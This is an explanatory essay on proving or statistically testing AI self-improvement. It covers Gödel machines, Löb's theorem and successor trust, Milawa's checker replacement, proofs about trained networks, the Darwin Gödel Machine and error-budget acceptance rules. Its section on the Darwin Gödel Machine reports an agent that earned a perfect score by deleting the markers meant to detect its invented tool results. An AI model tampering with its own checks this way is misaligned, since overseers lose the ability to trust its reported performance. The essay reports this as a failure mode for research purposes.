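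Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because continuing to search leaves open every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the inequality already compares the present rewrite with all of them. For example, if a rewrite worth 100 is available now and one worth 150 exists, but finding the better one would take so long that waiting is worth only 90, the machine should make the available rewrite.

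"Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting, given these axioms and this searcher. The rewrite may not be the best possible program, and if the searcher is slow, a rewrite can easily be better than waiting. The axioms must also describe the real computer and environment correctly, or the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The initial searcher is extremely slow because it divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and each program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, the search could take about 3,000 years to run a single step of that program. Schmidhuber's efficiency guarantee does not count this delay because it is a constant factor.

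Modern AI provers could replace the slow search, but they don't supply the axioms. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the practical difficulty. The axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty about the environment doesn't prevent a proof in principle, but nobody knows how to model a complex learning system well enough to prove useful theorems about its future performance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until language-model agents arrived. The agents that followed, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs.

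Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing resources must ignore improvements it can't prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That conclusion seems hasty, since engineers constantly adopt changes based on experiments, without proof.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Another difficulty would remain even with perfect axioms. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms that a program can list, together with rules of proof. If T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, then T cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

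Löb's theorem is more general. Write □S for "T proves S". The theorem states that

if T proves "□S → S", then T proves S.

T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The argument starts by using Gödel's method of self-reference to build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it does, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Combining this with L, T proves S. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □S.
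2. By assumption, T proves □S → S. It therefore proves □L → S.
3. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves S.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is the false statement 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is then equivalent to "T doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

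In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for a system building a successor. Suppose a program, A, controls the gates of a dam and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. A must decide whether to hand control to B, a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same T. A can't predict which actions B will choose, because B is built to work out things that A can't.

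A can prove that B will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". To approve B, it must also conclude that b really is safe, which requires

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that opening all the gates during a flood is safe. So A can't approve B on the general ground that B proves its actions safe. It would have to examine B's possible actions one by one.

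A Gödel machine may face the same obstacle, because a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher is useful only if the machine can rely on the searcher's later proofs. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove this from those same axioms.

One suggestion in the online discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* is to require a proof of safety with every proposed modification. The reply was that this is the obvious strategy the research started from. Löb's theorem makes the proof hard to find when the modification is a new decision-maker instead of a single action.

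Researchers have proposed several ways round it. One is to let A use a stronger system than B. A system T₁₀ can include an axiom that whatever T₉ proves is true, T₉ can include the same axiom about T₈, and so on down to T₀. A program that starts with T₁₀ can then begin a chain of ten approved successors, each using a weaker system than the last. The tenth uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

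Parametric polymorphism avoids this decline by making the goal temporary. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an agent using it can always approve a successor like itself, but its goal must be that the world stays safe for at least κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. The agent's reasoning allows that it might be inconsistent after that, but its goal doesn't cover that period, even though people who live beside the dam presumably want to remain safe then too.

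Another approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, for which Löb's theorem creates no such obstacle. Its simplest result concerns an agent that plans in advance how to respond to everything it might observe. If the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, and not on how it thinks, then any plan that involves rewriting itself has an equally good version that produces the same behaviour without a rewrite. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

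Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes everything beforehand has no later self to trust. For an agent that decides one action at a time, they must assume that its separate decisions already fit together, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". These results are also about stability, meaning that the agent has no wish to change itself, which doesn't show that any change would be an improvement.

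A less ambitious approach is to keep the old checker. B can propose any action but must attach a proof, which the fixed checker examines, so nobody has to prove that B is trustworthy in general. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the people who installed the checker have decided to trust T on other grounds. The proof-checked training loops already work this way, with outputs in place of actions.

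### How Milawa replaces its own checker

A program can also replace its own proof checker without first proving its logic sound, as the proof assistant Milawa does. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa starts with a simple proof checker inside a kernel of 1,700 lines. A kernel command replaces the current checker with a new one, but only if the current checker accepts a proof of a "fidelity claim". The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, a proof of the same statement exists that the original checker would accept.

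The original checker requires two steps to derive "B or A" from "A or B". The first introduces "not A, or A", and the second combines it with "A or B". The level 2 checker accepts the derivation as a single step, and the kernel installs this checker only after verifying a proof that the shortcut always corresponds to a valid longer proof. Level 10 adds a method for simplifying expressions under stated conditions. At level 11, the checker is in effect a complete theorem prover that can apply a sequence of tactics as one step.

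The intermediate levels are necessary because proofs about the most powerful checker would be impractically large if they were written entirely in the original small steps. Kookamara (2011), a set of slides on Davis's website, reports that the whole sequence contains 13,000 theorems and 8 gigabytes of proofs, which took 16 hours to check.

The fidelity claim avoids Löb's theorem because it compares two checkers:

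- The dam program needs: if T proves S, then S is true.
- Milawa needs: if the new checker accepts S, then the old checker would accept some proof of S.

The second statement is an ordinary theorem about what two programs do. It doesn't imply that S is true, or even that the logic is consistent. If the original checker is sound, so is every later one, but Milawa never has to prove that the original is sound.

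However, the logic can't grow. The level 11 checker makes proofs shorter but can't prove a statement that was unprovable at level 1. The fidelity claim also doesn't establish that the new checker is better, since a checker that rejects everything satisfies it. Milawa proves that a change preserves soundness, but Davis could tell that the new checkers were useful only by using them.

The original kernel still has to be justified from outside the system. According to ACL2's *Milawa* page, its correctness was at first an assumption. Magnus Myreen later used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that the machine code runs the kernel correctly. This was possible because HOL4's logic is considerably stronger than Milawa's. The proof about con-leche, Lean's AI-written kernel, likewise has to assume that a strong set theory is consistent.

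In an earlier paper also titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis report that the proof uncovered two minor bugs but no soundness fault. Users still have to trust HOL4, its model of the processor's instructions, an unverified 200-line C program that allocates memory, and the hardware.

### Proofs about trained networks

Davis could reason about the functions in Milawa's checkers one at a time, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

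If a task is small enough, you can prove that a network does it correctly by checking its output on every input. Suppose a network has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, and a computer can try them all. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to try in practice.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) looks for shorter proofs on a task of this kind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network calculates its answers, based on its weights. An explanation here might be that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it. In the example above, a program could measure how much more strongly the network attends to one number than to another for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, then use the results to calculate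 an upper limit on how often the network can be wrong over all 17 million inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation makes the bound weak or useless, but not false. In the original experiments, a better understanding of the network made the proofs shorter.

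The main obstacle was that small errors with no pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could shift the network's score for an answer by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift the score by 1. If their directions are random, the typical shift is only about 0.1. A network whose correct answer leads by 0.5 would then nearly always be right, but this proof couldn't show it. Gross and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, but the results would no longer be proofs.

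Their networks had a single layer and lacked the multilayer perceptrons that ordinary language models contain. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers that use the method. Other techniques can prove local properties of larger networks, such as that small changes to the pixels of one image don't change how a classifier labels it, but such a proof covers only inputs close to that image. A language model has many layers and no specification as simple as "return the largest number".

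### Why "better at research" has no specification

To prove that a change to itself is an improvement, a system needs a definition of "better", which even a complete theory of neural networks wouldn't provide. For research, there is no old program whose outputs could serve as the specification to define it.

A definition of improvement would have to list the problems that matter and value every possible answer to them. But next year's problems depend on this year's results, including the system's own, and the value of a result may depend on uses nobody has thought of yet. If the definition used a fixed list of unsolved problems, a new version of the system could do better by concentrating on the easy ones while becoming worse at finding new questions.

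Evaluating a change to a self-improving system also means considering its descendants, the later versions that develop from it. Suppose agent A scores 50% on a programming test and its best descendant reaches 52%, while agent B scores 45% but has a descendant that reaches 60%. B is the better starting point, even though A scores higher. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that coding agents with higher test scores don't always have more potential for further self-improvement. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), they therefore guide the search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. Schmidhuber's utility function would take all these future effects into account, which is partly why nobody can write the axioms for it.

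### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool made for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding the tool sounds like an improvement.

Their system changes the code around a language model, such as its tools and working procedures, but not the model. It begins with one agent that can run commands and edit files, and it archives every usable version.

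1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

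The last rule is very different from Schmidhuber's because it keeps weaker agents in the archive, since one of them may lead to a stronger agent later. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the method without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

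Zhang and colleagues openly state their main assumption, that a system's better score on coding tasks indicates that it is better at modifying itself. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* results count against this assumption. The system also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

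Tests can also fail because the agent alters them. A separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine was meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

### How errors add up over many changes

A fair test can still give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of accepting each useless change it tests. If it tests 40 useless changes and the tests are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

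Wu and colleagues control this total with an error budget. Before the system begins, its operator chooses δ, the acceptable probability of *ever* adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The k-th test may then wrongly accept with probability at most αₖ, where the values of αₖ add up to no more than δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

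P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)), which sums to δ because ½ + ⅙ + 1/12 + … = 1. The proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent, but each test must be valid for its candidate, for example because it uses fresh examples drawn after the candidate is fixed.

Later tests become stricter and need more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, one standard test detects a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − b if the number of examples is more than

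(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/b))².

The table applies this to a gain of two percentage points, with b = 10% and δ = 5%. The second column assumes independent tests of useless changes.

| Attempt | Wrong acceptance by then, every test at 5% | Wrong acceptance by then, with budget | Error allowed in this test | Examples sufficient for this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | at most 2.5% | 2.5% | 59,000 |
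| 10 | 40% | at most 4.5% | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 40 | 87% | at most 4.9% | 0.003% | 112,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | at most 4.95% | 0.0005% | 126,000 |

The error allowance for the hundredth test is about 5,000 times smaller than for the first, but the test needs only about twice as many examples. The size of the gain matters far more, because detecting a one-point gain takes four times as many examples as detecting a two-point gain. Small improvements therefore take many examples to confirm, even in the first test.

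If the number of examples can't grow, the system misses more of its real improvements. In a simulation with at most 512 observations per test, Wu and colleagues' method detected a modest gain 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth attempt. No test could have detected that gain more than 14.6% of the time at that level.

In another test of the method, on an image classifier, the first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate than its parent on 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool of images, and the system adopted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the reserved images, so the system kept the old version. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours.

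Their other experiments give less reason to prefer a lifetime budget. In a numerical task, adopting whatever looked better on a few examples led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the budget, this happened in none of 2,000 runs, but a separate 5% test for each change achieved the same result more efficiently. In simulations where the budget blocked more useless or harmful changes, nearly all of these would have had no effect on performance, and the system ended up slightly worse because it also rejected more good changes.

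*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead controls the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Each acceptance allows more risk in later tests, because one bad change is a smaller share of ten accepted changes than of two. With the paper's budget of 30% spread equally over 30 rounds, the allowed probability of wrongly accepting a change is 1% before the first acceptance and up to 10% after the ninth.

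The table compares acceptance rules for agents that edit their own prompts, memory and procedures, with results averaged over six combinations of model and task. TRUST is the paper's own method, PACE limits the error of each test separately, and the lifetime budget is the better of two versions of Wu and colleagues' method.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
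|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher test score | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Lifetime budget | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |

The lifetime budget accepted almost no changes because the validation sets had only 200 examples. By the formula above, a gain must be about 34 points for that many examples to detect it reliably on the first attempt. Surprisingly, accepting any change that raised the validation score made the final result only slightly worse, although nearly half of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. A few large improvements probably accounted for most of the gain under every successful rule. But the largest drop during a run averaged 5.0 points when any higher score was accepted, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

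TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, a change counts as bad only if it loses at least 10 points, so five accepted changes that each lost 9 points would leave the system 45 points worse without counting against the budget. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reusing validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding from data how large the correction should be.

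A lifetime budget can also stop improvement. Suppose no test ever produces evidence more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A test that accepts useless changes with probability αₖ then accepts real improvements with probability at most 1,000 × αₖ. Because the αₖ sum to at most δ, the expected number of acceptances over the system's life is at most 1,000 × δ, or 50 when δ is 5%. To continue beyond this, the system has to gather stronger evidence over time, for example from larger tests.

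All these bounds assume that the system can't alter the tests, the reserved examples or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues place them in a protected layer and require a separate argument for any change to it. Milawa's fidelity claim is such an argument for a proof checker. No equivalent exists for a new benchmark, because judging whether it measures research ability as well as the old one takes more than comparing two programs.
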